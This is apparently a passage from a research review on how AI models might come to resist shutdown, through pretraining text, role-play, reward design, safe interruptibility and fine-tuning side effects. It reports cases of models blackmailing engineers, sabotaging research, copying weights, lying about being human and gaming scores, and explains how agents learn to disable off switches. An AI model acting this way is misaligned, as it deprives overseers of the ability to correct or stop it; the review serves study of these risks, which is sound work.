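In AI, signals such as pain would have to come from the developers, as a thought experiment by Byrnes shows. Byrnes imagines a designer called Ev, who creates the first humans and then leaves them alone for 100,000 years. She wants them to avoid injury, so she gives them a system for detecting damage and an innate dislike of what it detects. AI developers are in Ev's position because they write the reward function, and nothing requires them to include anything like pain. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* describes the thought experiment as a way of reconciling the analogy to evolution with the analogy to learning within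 one life.

By default, the training signals for AI systems don't depend on the system's own survival. In pretraining, a language model can predict a sentence about drowning correctly or incorrectly without being in any danger itself. In reinforcement learning, rewards usually depend on the quality of an answer or the success of a task. Someone could accept everything Byrnes and Pope say about learning and still have no reason to think this training will create a drive to survive.

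An AI model could develop a drive for self-preservation even without a pain signal. People come to value dogs and relatives without an innate reward for each one, and a model might come to value staying in operation if that regularly coincided with reward. It could also copy self-preservation from people or work out that surviving is useful.

Developers could also deliberately add a counterpart of pain. For example, they might give a robot a negative reward during training whenever a sensor detected damage, because repairs are expensive. The learning analogy would then give us good reason to expect the robot to avoid whatever usually came before damage, including things its developers had not thought of. A chatbot has no body to repair, so its developers have much less reason to add such a signal.

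## Can a model pick up self-preservation from the text it is pretrained on?

A language model has no body to protect, but it is pretrained on novels, diaries and news reports in which people run from fires and plead for their lives. It learns to predict what these people do next. A later prompt can put the model in a similar position, and it may then respond as they would.

### How a model learns the part

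Suppose a training text begins "The ice cracked under her boots, so she" and continues "lay flat and crawled back to the shore". A network that predicts this continuation scores better than one that predicts she will keep walking. After many such examples, the network predicts that people will try to stay alive. It learns in the same way from science fiction, in which computers often fight attempts to shut them down.

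*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) explains how a prompt can lead a model to play a character that tries to preserve itself. A chatbot's conversations usually begin with hidden text that introduces a helpful AI assistant, and the model continues the dialogue as that assistant probably would. If a user adds that engineers will wipe the assistant tonight, the conversation starts to look like a story about a rogue machine, and the most likely continuation may then be that the machine resists.

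Users can cause this without meaning to, because each message adds to the description of the character. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened to blackmail users and claimed to be in love with them, though its developers had not wanted it to have that personality.

Shanahan and colleagues compare the model to an improvising performer who has not settled on one character. A chatbot playing twenty questions need not choose an object at the start. It can give answers consistent with the earlier ones, so it may name a different object if the user regenerates the final answer. Similarly, a chatbot that says it is afraid of being switched off might say the opposite if the user regenerated its reply.

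### How this compares with social learning

The closest parallel in animals is how young rhesus monkeys learned to fear snakes by watching frightened monkeys. But the young monkeys already had bodies that could feel fear, and they learned only when to feel it. A language model learns which words and actions go with danger, without inheriting the pain or hunger that causes them in people.

A model can copy a human reason that could not apply to it. In an early test of OpenAI's GPT-4, researchers had the model hire a worker online to help with a visual puzzle that websites use to keep out robots. When the worker asked if it was a robot, GPT-4 said it had a vision impairment. Quanta Magazine points out that the internet is full of accounts of people with poor sight struggling with these puzzles.

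Marks and colleagues give examples of models talking as if they were human. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained the craving for sugar by referring to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, which was running vending machines, promised to deliver a customer's order in person and said it was wearing a blazer and tie. Its developers probably didn't train it to say this. A wish to go on living could carry over from human text in the same way.

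The monkeys also learned to fear snakes and crocodiles much more readily than flowers and rabbits. Pretraining has no similar bias towards real dangers. If books often described people fleeing from flowers, a model would learn to predict that. Models also learn to predict characters who accept death calmly, so the text doesn't give them one fixed attitude towards death. However, Marks and colleagues note that characters who are comfortable with being turned off or modified are rare in fiction, which leaves a model with few examples to copy.

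### Early evidence from what models say

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues found that some forms of reinforcement learning from human preferences made chatbots more likely to express a desire for self-preservation. Developers use this training partly to make models safer, so the result was surprising.

The study measured what models say, which may differ from what they do. It also could not show whether the desire came from pretraining, because it compared different amounts of fine-tuning. To test the effect of pretraining text, researchers have to change the text and keep the rest of the training the same.

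### What happens when researchers change the text

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, did this with models of 6.9 billion weights. They pretrained each one on about 500 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, followed by another 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text. The models had the same design but read different things about AI:

- The unfiltered model read ordinary web text, including what people write about AI.
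- The filtered model read text from which the researchers had removed most discussion of AI.
- Two other models read the unfiltered text plus about 1% of artificial documents, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

The filter removed any document that mentioned HAL 9000 or Skynet, the computer in the *Terminator* films, as well as documents that mentioned AI companies or used common technical terms. It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining text. The artificial documents included science fiction, news articles, research papers and textbook chapters. Each described an AI facing a choice, what the AI did and why.

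The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with a choice between an "aligned" action, which the model's developers would want, and a "misaligned" one. Claude Opus 4.5 had written the questions from existing work on AI safety. For the 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts, the researchers had generated artificial documents about similar situations, with an average of about 2,800 of each kind per question. They held out the other 1,503 questions, which came from a textbook, and generated no documents for them.

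The table shows the percentage of misaligned choices before and after fine-tuning. In the tests after fine-tuning, a prompt described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

| Text about AI | Article questions, before | Textbook questions, before | Article questions, after | Textbook questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
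| Unfiltered, plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Unfiltered, plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

Filtering text about AI out of the pretraining data reduced misaligned choices, which is good evidence that ordinary writing about AI affects how a model expects an AI to behave. The filter removed safety research and news as well as science fiction, and any of these could have caused the reduction, so the result doesn't show that science fiction was responsible.

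The documents about well-behaved AI had a much larger effect than filtering, including on the textbook questions, so the model had learned more than the right answers for particular situations. Many of these documents describe an AI that considers doing something harmful and decides against it. The filtered model had seen almost nothing about such decisions, which may explain the difference.

The documents about badly behaved AI increased misaligned choices by only six percentage points on the article questions and made no difference on the textbook questions. But when the researchers instead added a smaller number of them in the last 1% of training, the model chose the misaligned action on 74% of the article questions and 68% of the textbook questions. A model choosing at random would do so half the time, so this model was clearly more likely to choose the misaligned action, while the unfiltered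 model was slightly more likely to choose the aligned one.

After fine-tuning, the model trained on documents about bad behaviour throughout pretraining unexpectedly made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered and filtered models. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model may need a clear representation of bad behaviour before fine-tuning can train it away. This can't be the whole explanation, because the models trained on such documents only near the end still made more misaligned choices than the unfiltered model after fine-tuning. The model that received them last made misaligned choices 43% of the time, compared with 38% for the unfiltered model.

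### How much of this is about shutdown?

Some of the questions are directly about self-preservation. In one, an AI finds a way to copy its weights to a server that its developers do not control. In another, an AI's operators ask it to find ways to keep running after an independent body orders a shutdown. Others are about whether an AI should report a security flaw or admit uncertainty. Tice and colleagues list the most common topics but give misalignment rates only for all the questions combined.

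A low overall rate of misaligned choices could hide a high rate on one topic. If a fifth of the questions were about shutdown, a model could choose the misaligned action in 45% of those and in none of the others, and its overall rate would still be 9%. Such an extreme split is unlikely, but the published rates don't rule it out. The experiment therefore shows that pretraining text can change a model's choices across a set of situations that includes shutdown, but it doesn't measure how much the text changes shutdown resistance.

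There are other reasons to be careful about applying the results to commercial models. The models in the study were small and only had to choose between two written answers. Training each one took about 20,000 hours on specialised chips, so the researchers could not repeat the runs to measure how much the results varied by chance. They fine-tuned the models on example conversations and pairs of better and worse answers, but did not use the reinforcement learning on reasoning and other checkable tasks that leading developers now use.

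### Why Claude behaved worse under another name

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied larger models that could use tools. In tests with fictional scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers considered three explanations. Safety training might have encouraged the blackmail by mistake, training for other abilities might have produced it as a side effect, or safety training might have left a gap, so that Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

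They think the gap in safety training is largely responsible. Most of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary conversations without tools, so it may not have taught the model how to behave as an agent with access to a company's email. In a dramatic situation, the model would then act like an AI in a story.

A test with different names supports this. In a scenario that gave the AI a chance to sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI had a name other than Claude, though it still misbehaved fairly often under its own name. The change of name apparently weakened the model's connection with the character that Anthropic had trained.

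The researchers also trained pretrained models on new documents before fine-tuning them as assistants. Some of the documents explained Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave and why. The rest were fiction about AI characters who behaved well, often in ordinary but difficult conversations. Training on a large mixture of the two reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

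This is good evidence that training on certain text can reduce the behaviour, but weaker evidence that text caused it, because the training could also reduce behaviour that had another cause. Kutasov and colleagues also argue against the other two explanations on the grounds that their models improved during reinforcement learning. But they used only training tasks aimed at making the model harmless, so the experiment could not show whether training for other abilities, such as coding, had made Claude more willing to resist shutdown. The filtering experiment by Tice and colleagues is better evidence about the cause, because it removed existing text instead of adding text to correct the behaviour.

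The two groups also disagree about how useful stories are. Tice and colleagues added fiction with admirable AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful AI companion, but it worked much less well than their documents about specific dilemmas. They suggest this may be because fiction spends many words on plot and scenery, or because their models were too small to apply its lessons to more serious situations. Stories did work for Kutasov and colleagues, who used larger models and stories that described the characters' reasoning and emotions in detail. Nobody has yet tested which of these differences matters.

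### Training a character or an action

The same Anthropic study found that showing Claude the right action worked better when the examples also explained the values behind it. The researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI turned down a chance to misbehave, in situations much like those in the tests. The average rate of misbehaviour across tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

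The researchers then tried examples in which a user faced the ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice. With 3 million tokens of these examples, the model misbehaved about 1% of the time, the same as with 85 million tokens of situations resembling the tests. It also did better on a broader set of safety tests.

Marks and colleagues' theory of personas offers an explanation. They suggest that fine-tuning a model on an answer makes its Assistant character more like the kind of person who would give that answer. A refusal alone is weak evidence about that person, who might be honest or might just suspect a trap. A refusal that includes reasons provides more evidence. In their analogy, praising a child for bullying could teach the child to bully, but praising the child for playing a bully in a school play would not.

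Some evidence for this theory comes from inside the models. Researchers found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that became stronger after they trained the model on harmful answers. The same pattern appeared when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters. Suppressing it reduced the bad behaviour, so the model seemed to be reusing a kind of character it had learned about in pretraining.

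The improvement from Kutasov and colleagues' documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, which also improved models that had not been trained on the documents. In Perez's result, by contrast, reinforcement learning made models worse. The two results are compatible because reinforcement learning can strengthen or weaken a tendency from pretraining, depending on which answers it rewards.

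Even after this training, models answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe. Kutasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had not fully adopted the Claude persona. If so, a copied habit of resisting shutdown might still appear when a prompt draws the model out of character.

### Is the model only playing a role?

Some people find this explanation reassuring. Maarten Boudry, a philosopher writing for Human Progress, thinks that when Claude blackmailed the engineer, it was continuing a story full of heavy-handed hints. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, told Quanta Magazine that we imagine chatbots want to survive because they use language so well, whereas nobody worries that Sora, OpenAI's video generator, will try to prevent its shutdown so that it can finish a video.

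If models are playing roles, a change in the story should change what they do. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) found this in a simulation where two agents were running out of energy. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83.3% of trials, but in only 16.7% when the prompt described the situation as a game. These percentages and the variation between trials are consistent with only six trials per prompt, which would mean five attacks with one prompt and one with the other. None of the other four models in that comparison attacked with either prompt, although they were presumably trained on many of the same stories. Pretraining text may therefore give a model a role to play without determining whether the model plays it.

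Tice and colleagues found something similar when they checked their questions with GPT-5.2. Acting as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time. When they asked it which action a misaligned AI would choose, it picked that action 99% of the time. A model can therefore predict how a misaligned AI would behave without behaving that way itself.

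It is less clear whether a model is anything more than the roles it plays. Shanahan and colleagues say that a chatbot is "role-play all the way down", with no true self behind the characters. Marks and colleagues are unsure. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message about a coin toss, in which heads meant Claude would get a probability problem and tails meant it would get a request to help poison a city's water. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. In repeated versions of this test, the pretrained model usually gave the two results about equal chances. Claude's preferences were affecting what it wrote as the user, which is hard to explain if it has those preferences only when it writes as the Assistant.

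Whichever view is right, the behaviour can cause harm even if it is role-play. If a model acting as a frightened computer sends a threatening email, the recipient gets a real threat. If it copies its weights to another server, the copy exists whether or not the model cared about surviving. Shanahan and colleagues accept that the distinction between playing an agent and being one starts to look "a little moot" once a chatbot can use tools such as email.

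The comparison with acting may even be too reassuring. An actor who plays a murderer doesn't hurt anyone, because the actor knows the knife is a prop and has their own reasons not to kill. If a model does nothing but play roles, it has no separate self that could drop the part when its actions would cause real harm. Any restraint has to come from the character it is playing or from limits on what it can do.

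The role-play explanation still helps developers predict when a model will resist shutdown and decide how to remedy it. It suggests testing models under different names and in both dramatic and dull situations, and giving them better characters to copy. It is not a reason to trust models with more power. Mitchell warns that a system with access to someone's bank account could do catastrophic harm even if it were only playing a role, and Boudry would not give today's agents unrestricted access to anyone's bank account or email.

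## When does fine-tuning teach a model to avoid shutdown?

Reinforcement learning can teach a system to avoid shutdown if shutdown reduces its total reward. This can happen even if the developers leave shutdown out of the reward function, because a system that stops early misses any reward it would have received later.

### How much reward a shutdown costs

An agent in reinforcement learning tries to maximise its return, which is the sum of its rewards with later ones counting for less:

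*G* = *r*₁ + *γr*₂ + *γ*²*r*₃ + …

Each *r* is the reward for one step, and *γ* is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Suppose an agent receives no more reward once someone stops it, so being stopped is worth 0. If *γ* is 0.9 and every step earns +1, continuing indefinitely is worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10, so the agent has a reason to avoid being stopped. If every step earns −1, continuing is worth −10, and the agent does better if someone stops it.

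Developers often deduct a little reward for each step, so that the agent doesn't waste time, and add a larger reward for finishing. Suppose a task takes ten steps, each step deducts 0.1 and finishing adds 5. Ignoring the discount, continuing is worth 5 − 1 = 4 at the start and 4.9 when one step is left. Once the task is finished, every further step would lose 0.1, so stopping is better. The same reward function gives the agent a reason to avoid shutdown during the task and to accept it afterwards.

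The numbers also determine how many extra steps the agent will take to avoid being stopped. If disabling the off switch takes two extra steps, the agent's reward falls by 0.2. An agent at the start of the task that faces a probability *p* of shutdown stands to lose 4*p* on average, so disabling the switch is worthwhile if *p* is above 5%. An agent without foresight can still learn to disable the switch by trial and error, but only if it sometimes does so during training and gets more reward as a result.

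### An ideal agent that can die

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved general results about rewards and death for AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learner that no real computer could run. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could produce, gives more weight to simpler ones and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward.

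"Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" defines death as the point after which the agent observes nothing and takes no more actions. AIXI's probabilities for its next observation can add up to less than 1, and the paper interprets the shortfall as AIXI's estimate of the chance that it is about to die. If AIXI gives a 60% chance to seeing a light and 30% to seeing darkness, the missing 10% is its estimated risk of death.

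Martin and colleagues prove that a reward-maximising agent treats this kind of death exactly like a state that it can never leave and that always gives a reward of 0. The agent can therefore take death into account without explicitly representing it.

Two of their theorems concern an agent that already knows how its environment works. If its rewards are never negative, it will not take an action that leads to certain immediate death, as long as some other action has a value above 0. If its rewards are all negative, it will take a fatal action whenever one is available. Changing the range of rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 can therefore make a self-preserving agent suicidal. Adding the same number to every reward normally doesn't change which behaviour is best, but it can here because the agent's actions determine how many rewards it receives, and the value of death stays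 at 0 while the other rewards change.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example in which an agent chooses between two actions at every step. The first is safe and earns 1. The second earns 2 but has a 50% chance of ending everything before the agent collects the reward. The first step's reward counts for a half, the second's for a quarter, and so on. Always choosing the safe action is worth 1 and always choosing the dangerous one is worth 2/3, so the agent chooses the safe action. If the designers subtracted 3 from both rewards, the safe action would be worth −2 and the dangerous one −1/3, so the agent would choose the dangerous action.

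Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety measure. An agent with only negative rewards would try to destroy itself as soon as it was competent enough, instead of improving itself further. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would be dangerous too, and that giving it a fairly safe way to destroy itself would be hard.

Wyeth and Hutter question whether AIXI's missing probability has much to do with death. They know of no strong argument that it tends to match the real chance of dying, and they think ignorance is an equally natural interpretation, because some of the programs AIXI considers stop making predictions. Their objection is about how to interpret AIXI's beliefs, and it doesn't affect the calculations for an agent whose rewards actually stop when someone turns it off.

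### Why a survivor underestimates the danger

AIXI has to learn about its environment, and it can only learn while it is alive. Suppose a simpler learner thinks it is equally likely to be in a safe world or in one where each step carries a 10% risk of death. Every step it survives makes the safe world seem more likely. After 22 steps, it gives the dangerous world a probability of only 9% and estimates a 0.9% risk of dying on the next step, although the risk is still 10% if the world is dangerous.

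Martin and colleagues prove a more general version of this. As AIXI survives, its estimate of the risk of death from its actions falls towards zero, whatever the true risk. Only observing its own death could correct the estimate. The bold animals that survived in the earlier natural selection example were in the same position.

AIXI becomes overconfident only about risks it has taken and survived, so it doesn't necessarily conclude that it is immortal. If it believes that jumping off a cliff would kill it, it never jumps, so it gets no evidence against that belief.

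Most reinforcement learning avoids this problem because the learning algorithm keeps running after the agent fails. When an episode (one attempt at a task) ends early, the algorithm records the low return and adjusts the weights for the next attempt.

### Learning to get around an off switch

In 2016, Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford considered how people could interrupt an agent during training without teaching it to avoid interruptions. They called this safe interruptibility. Newspapers described the work as Google's "big red button" for stopping dangerous AI, but *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) calls that description misleading. A kill switch is easy to install, but it is hard to train an agent that doesn't learn to avoid it.

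Orseau and Armstrong showed that whether training teaches a model to avoid shutdown depends partly on the learning algorithm. Suppose a warehouse robot earns a reward of 6 for sorting boxes indoors and 10 for fetching boxes from the yard. On half its trips to the yard, an operator takes control and steers it back inside, so it earns nothing. An algorithm called Sarsa learns the value of an action from what the robot does next, including what the operator makes it do. It values a trip to the yard at 5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors.

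Another algorithm, Q-learning, learns the value of an action by assuming that the robot will take the best available action next. When the operator turns the robot round halfway across the yard, Q-learning still values that position by what the robot could have earned by going on, so the trip keeps its value of 10 and the robot continues to go out. Orseau and Armstrong found that Q-learning was already safely interruptible in this sense and that Sarsa needed only a simple change to become so.

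Q-learning loses this advantage if an interruption ends the episode. There is then no next action to consider, so the algorithm records that half the trips to the yard led to 0. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) points out that an agent can learn to avoid shutdown without any information about the off switch. If it happens to lock a door that the operator needs to use, its trials last longer and earn more reward, so it learns to lock the door. Switching off the learning algorithm whenever someone presses the button doesn't solve the problem, because the agent still collects less reward in trials that end early. The paper proposes moving an interrupted agent into a simulation in which it still appears to be earning reward.

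*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned the problem into a small test for learning agents, which should neither seek interruptions nor avoid them. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reuses the test and gives the figures used here. The agent has to cross a 7-by-8 grid, and one square on the direct route has a 50% chance of freezing it for the rest of the episode. The direct route takes eight steps and scores 42 if the agent isn't frozen. A detour to a button that disables the freezing takes 12 steps and scores 38.

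The designers want the agent to take the direct route and accept the risk. But if a frozen run scores 0, the direct route averages only 21, so an agent that maximises its average score will press the button, which the reward function doesn't penalise. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) includes the same task in a set of tests for language models.

A more recent approach changes the reward instead of the algorithm. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents in grids where pressing a button made the game last longer. Their reward function gives an agent less reward when it keeps choosing games of the same length, so the agent does best by varying the length at random. The agent still gets more reward for doing well in the time it has. The trained agents performed almost as well as possible at each length and showed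 almost no preference for longer games. This is good evidence that developers can train agents to work well without also training them to prolong their work, although a grid is much simpler than the tasks people give to language models.

### How reinforcement learning scores language models

A chatbot earns no reward for each moment it keeps running. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains that an episode usually ends when the model produces a marker that its answer is complete, and the reward comes then. The model therefore ends most of its own episodes.

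The usual exception is a limit on length. *DAPO* (2025), a paper on a system for training models to reason, reports that the default was to punish answers that hit the limit. This sometimes penalised sound reasoning just for being long, and training became more stable when the researchers ignored answers that hit the limit instead. They also tried a penalty that grows the further an answer runs past a set length. Another method, ThinkPrune, gives no reward to answers above a limit and gradually lowers that limit.

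These penalties do reduce a model's reward when its answer is cut off. But the model can't move the limit, so it can only learn to finish sooner, and a penalty for length discourages it from staying active without a purpose. If the model had tools that could extend its own time limit and it earned more reward when it used them, it could instead learn to extend the limit.

Many developers train language models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model attempts the same task several times and each attempt gets a score. An attempt's advantage is its score minus the group's average. Training makes attempts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

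Suppose a user asks the model to stop halfway through a task, but the automatic grader checks only whether the task was finished. In six of eight attempts, the model ignores the request and scores 1. In the other two, it complies and scores 0. The average score is 0.75, so the advantage is +0.25 for ignoring the request and −0.75 for complying. The table shows what happens if the developers change the scores.

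| Eight attempts | Score for ignoring | Score for complying | Advantage of ignoring | Advantage of complying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six ignore the request, two comply | 1 | 0 | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| The same, with 2 added to every score | 3 | 2 | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| The same, but only complying scores | 0 | 1 | −0.25 | +0.75 |
| All eight ignore the request | 1 | none comply | 0 | none comply |

Raising or lowering every score by 2 changes nothing, so Martin and colleagues' result about positive and negative rewards does not apply to this kind of training. A stopped attempt does not have a fixed value of 0, because its effect depends on how it scored compared with the other attempts. Developers who want to avoid teaching shutdown resistance have to check that complying with a stop request scores at least as well as ignoring it.

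As the last row shows, if every attempt ignores the request, they all get the same score and the model learns nothing from comparing them, even if the developers would have rewarded compliance. The developers might first have to give the model examples of complying.

If no stop request appears in training, reinforcement learning does not directly teach the model how to respond to one. Training still changes the weights, however, which can affect how the model responds to situations that were not in training. The model may become more or less likely to accept shutdown depending on how it generalises, and researchers have to find this out by experiment.

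### Teaching self-preservation by example

Most of these experiments use supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers instead of rewards. The most direct approach is to train on examples of self-preservation. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (De la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) did this with Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model.

They wrote a set of principles that made continued operation a central value. The principles told the assistant to argue against shutdown by pointing to losses such as unfinished work, but also to admit its conflict of interest and accept that people have the final say. GPT-4.1 then wrote three answers to each of 454 prompts, such as "Are you alive?", which gave 1,362 examples. The researchers prepared three versions of these:

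- The first version used GPT-4.1's original answers.
- In the second, GPT-4.1 rewrote the answers to give fuller reasons for the assistant's wish to continue.
- In the third, another model removed the assistant's personal stake but kept its recommendations, so it might still argue that a replacement would disrupt people's work.

They trained three models on each version and tested them in 36 scenarios involving shutdown, replacement or loss of access. Another model talked to each trained model for up to eight turns, then rated the trained model's self-preservation from 1 to 10, where 5 to 7 means clear attempts to delay or negotiate and 8 to 10 means persistent resistance. The models trained on the fuller reasons scored highest. In a related comparison, models trained on similar rewrites by two Qwen models averaged 7.6 and 7.7.

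In one scenario, the model worked at a university help desk that was moving to a new system. The user kept asking for a short note about an incident, but the model recommended keeping itself available during the move because of what it knew about earlier problems. It received an 8, although it did not refuse the request or deceive anyone.

This result shows that a model can learn self-preservation from short question-and-answer examples and carry it into longer conversations in a new role. It is weaker evidence that the reasons made the difference, because the third version also contained arguments for keeping the system. Kutasov and colleagues found that explaining Claude's values made its good behaviour generalise better, and the same technique seems to work for behaviour that developers don't want.

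### Side effects of unrelated examples

Developers are unlikely to train a commercial model to argue for its own survival, so it matters more whether other training can have this effect by accident. *When AI Says It Feels* (Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba, 2026) describes an experiment by James Chua and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on text in which the model claimed to be conscious. The models then expressed sadness about shutdown and a desire for autonomy, although the training text did not mention either. The effect was larger in GPT-4.1 than in two models with public weights. The models still cooperated on practical tasks.

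The training examples in *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), by Mia Taylor and colleagues, had even less to do with survival. They included more than a thousand short, harmless tasks, such as writing a poem, in which the assistant exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task well. After supervised fine-tuning on these, GPT-4.1 sometimes tried to evade shutdown in tests. The model learned from written examples of cheating rather than by being rewarded for cheating, so the result does not show that reinforcement learning would have the same effect.

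In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) looked for such effects on a much larger scale. They automated the search for sets of about 150 ordinary-looking examples that would cause an unexpected behaviour in Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model. Resisting shutdown was one of eight behaviours they targeted, and they tested it with 80 prompts, most of which announced a shutdown, pause or replacement. Some did so in passing, for example by mentioning that engineers would delete the model that night and then asking for a grocery list. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 1, and the original model averaged less than 0.06.

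The search found 6,575 datasets that increased their target behaviour, including hundreds for every behaviour. Of these datasets, 72% also worked on five other models, the largest of which had 14 billion weights. A dataset's effect was hard to predict from its examples. One dataset contained everyday questions unrelated to distress, but a model trained on it responded to criticism with repeated apologies. Researchers in machine learning, 21 in total, tried to predict what various datasets would do. In 63% of attempts, they named a behaviour that the dataset caused, compared with 50% for random guesses.

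The researchers later added ten more behaviours and retrained the model on 540 datasets, 30 for each of the 18 behaviours. Of the datasets that produced their intended behaviour again, 71% made the model resist shutdown, whichever behaviour the search had targeted. A dataset counted only if it raised resistance well above the level found after training on random samples of ordinary examples, so the increase was not just a normal result of fine-tuning.

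Ye and colleagues suggest a simple explanation for why shutdown resistance was so common. The original model often answered questions about shutdown with a disclaimer or a standard refusal. Fine-tuning made it more willing to engage with them, which made it more likely to argue for staying on. If so, the new examples weakened a trained habit of avoiding the subject rather than creating a desire to survive. Claude similarly seemed to fall back on pretraining where its safety training left a gap.

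The search selected these datasets for their strange effects, so the 71% figure doesn't estimate how often ordinary fine-tuning causes shutdown resistance. The increases were often modest, and about a third of the datasets did not reliably reproduce their intended effect when the researchers trained on them again. Each test was a single prompt and answer, so the tests measured whether a model argues against shutdown, not whether it would interfere with it.

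But side effects do occur in commercial models. Ye and colleagues report that Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on a set of examples about business skills, which turned out to have made the model more dishonest after its release. Developers who test only for the skill they are teaching could miss a change in how a model responds to shutdown.

### Training the behaviour away

Supervised fine-tuning can also reduce self-interested behaviour. De la Fuente and Conmy studied a method by Chloe Li and colleagues (2026) that trains Qwen3-32B to answer questions in the spirit of a philosophy of impermanence, which should make it less attached to continuing to exist. The main training set consisted of 9,963 answers by Claude Opus. The researchers then gave the model fictional scenarios in which it could commit murder or exfiltration, which means sending material out without permission, and averaged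 the rates of the two.

The original model misbehaved in about 40% to 46% of tests, and a version that Li and colleagues had released misbehaved in about 10%. Training on the philosophical answers also made the model worse at difficult science questions. De la Fuente and Conmy avoided most of this loss by mixing in 2,956 of the model's own answers to ordinary prompts, and misbehaviour stayed at 4%.

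The order of training mattered a great deal. In a separate run, the researchers trained the model first on the philosophical answers and then on the ordinary ones, which contained nothing about survival or misconduct. The model recovered its ability to answer science questions, but its misbehaviour rose to 41%, almost as high as before any of this training.

Training the model on documents about the philosophy before training it on example answers made the improvement last longer. During further training on ordinary examples, a model trained without the documents lost up to 88% of its improvement, while one trained on the documents first lost up to 39%. The researchers ran this comparison only once, so the exact difference is uncertain. Even so, developers who train away shutdown resistance early and then teach the model other things need to test for it again at the end.

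### Rewarding or punishing talk of survival

Fewer studies isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Ishikawa and colleagues used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to train five small models, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, to talk more like people. They wrote 100 questions in ten categories, including the desire for self-preservation and the fear of death, and used 90 for training. A typical question was "Do you want to continue existing?" Each model gave several answers to each question, and a copy of the original model scored them for how well they expressed feelings, intentions and self-awareness.

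The researchers also trained each model with the sign of the reward reversed, so that the most human-sounding answers received the lowest reward. They repeated both kinds of training five times for each model, for 50 runs in total. They asked Qwen3-4B whether it felt anxious that its existence would end. After training with the normal reward, its answer was yes and described awareness of mortality as "a fundamental part of being human". After training with the reversed reward, its answer was that it had no self that could be anxious.

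The two versions started with the same weights and differed only in which answers earned reward, so the comparison is good evidence that reinforcement learning can strengthen or weaken what a model says about wanting to survive. But the training rewarded such statements directly, so the result provides little evidence about training on unrelated tasks such as coding. The researchers also didn't test whether the models would do anything to prevent a shutdown.

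Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that training closer to the ordinary kind, which rewarded answers people preferred, led models to express a stronger desire for self-preservation. People may have preferred answers that sounded engaged or confident without intending to reward a wish to survive, but the study did not establish this. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) notes that larger models in the study also expressed a stronger preference for keeping their goals.

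Reinforcement learning can also have side effects. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), cited by Ye and colleagues, found that models that learned to exploit flaws in Anthropic's own training tasks became misaligned in other ways. Unlike the models in *School of Reward Hacks*, these earned reward for cheating. This finding makes it more plausible that rewarding one kind of bad behaviour could affect how a model responds to shutdown, but it does not measure shutdown resistance.

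### Are models trained to reason more likely to seek survival?

Developers use a lot of reinforcement learning to teach models to reason through long problems, so comparing these models with others might show whether reinforcement learning encourages self-preservation. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) made such a comparison using InstrumentalEval, a set of tests for instrumental goals such as avoiding shutdown. The researchers tested three versions of a model at each of two sizes, 4 billion and 30 billion weights: a pretrained model, an "instruct" model trained to follow instructions and a "thinking" model trained for longer reasoning.

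A short addition to each model's test prompt either encouraged or discouraged instrumental behaviour. The table shows how often the instruct and thinking models displayed this behaviour. Each figure for encouragement is the rate under discouragement plus the reported difference between the two prompts.

| Model | Prompt discourages it | Prompt encourages it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, instruct | 4.2% | 71.8% |
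| 4 billion, thinking | 9.9% | 81.7% |
| 30 billion, instruct | 2.8% | 81.7% |
| 30 billion, thinking | 4.2% | 73.2% |

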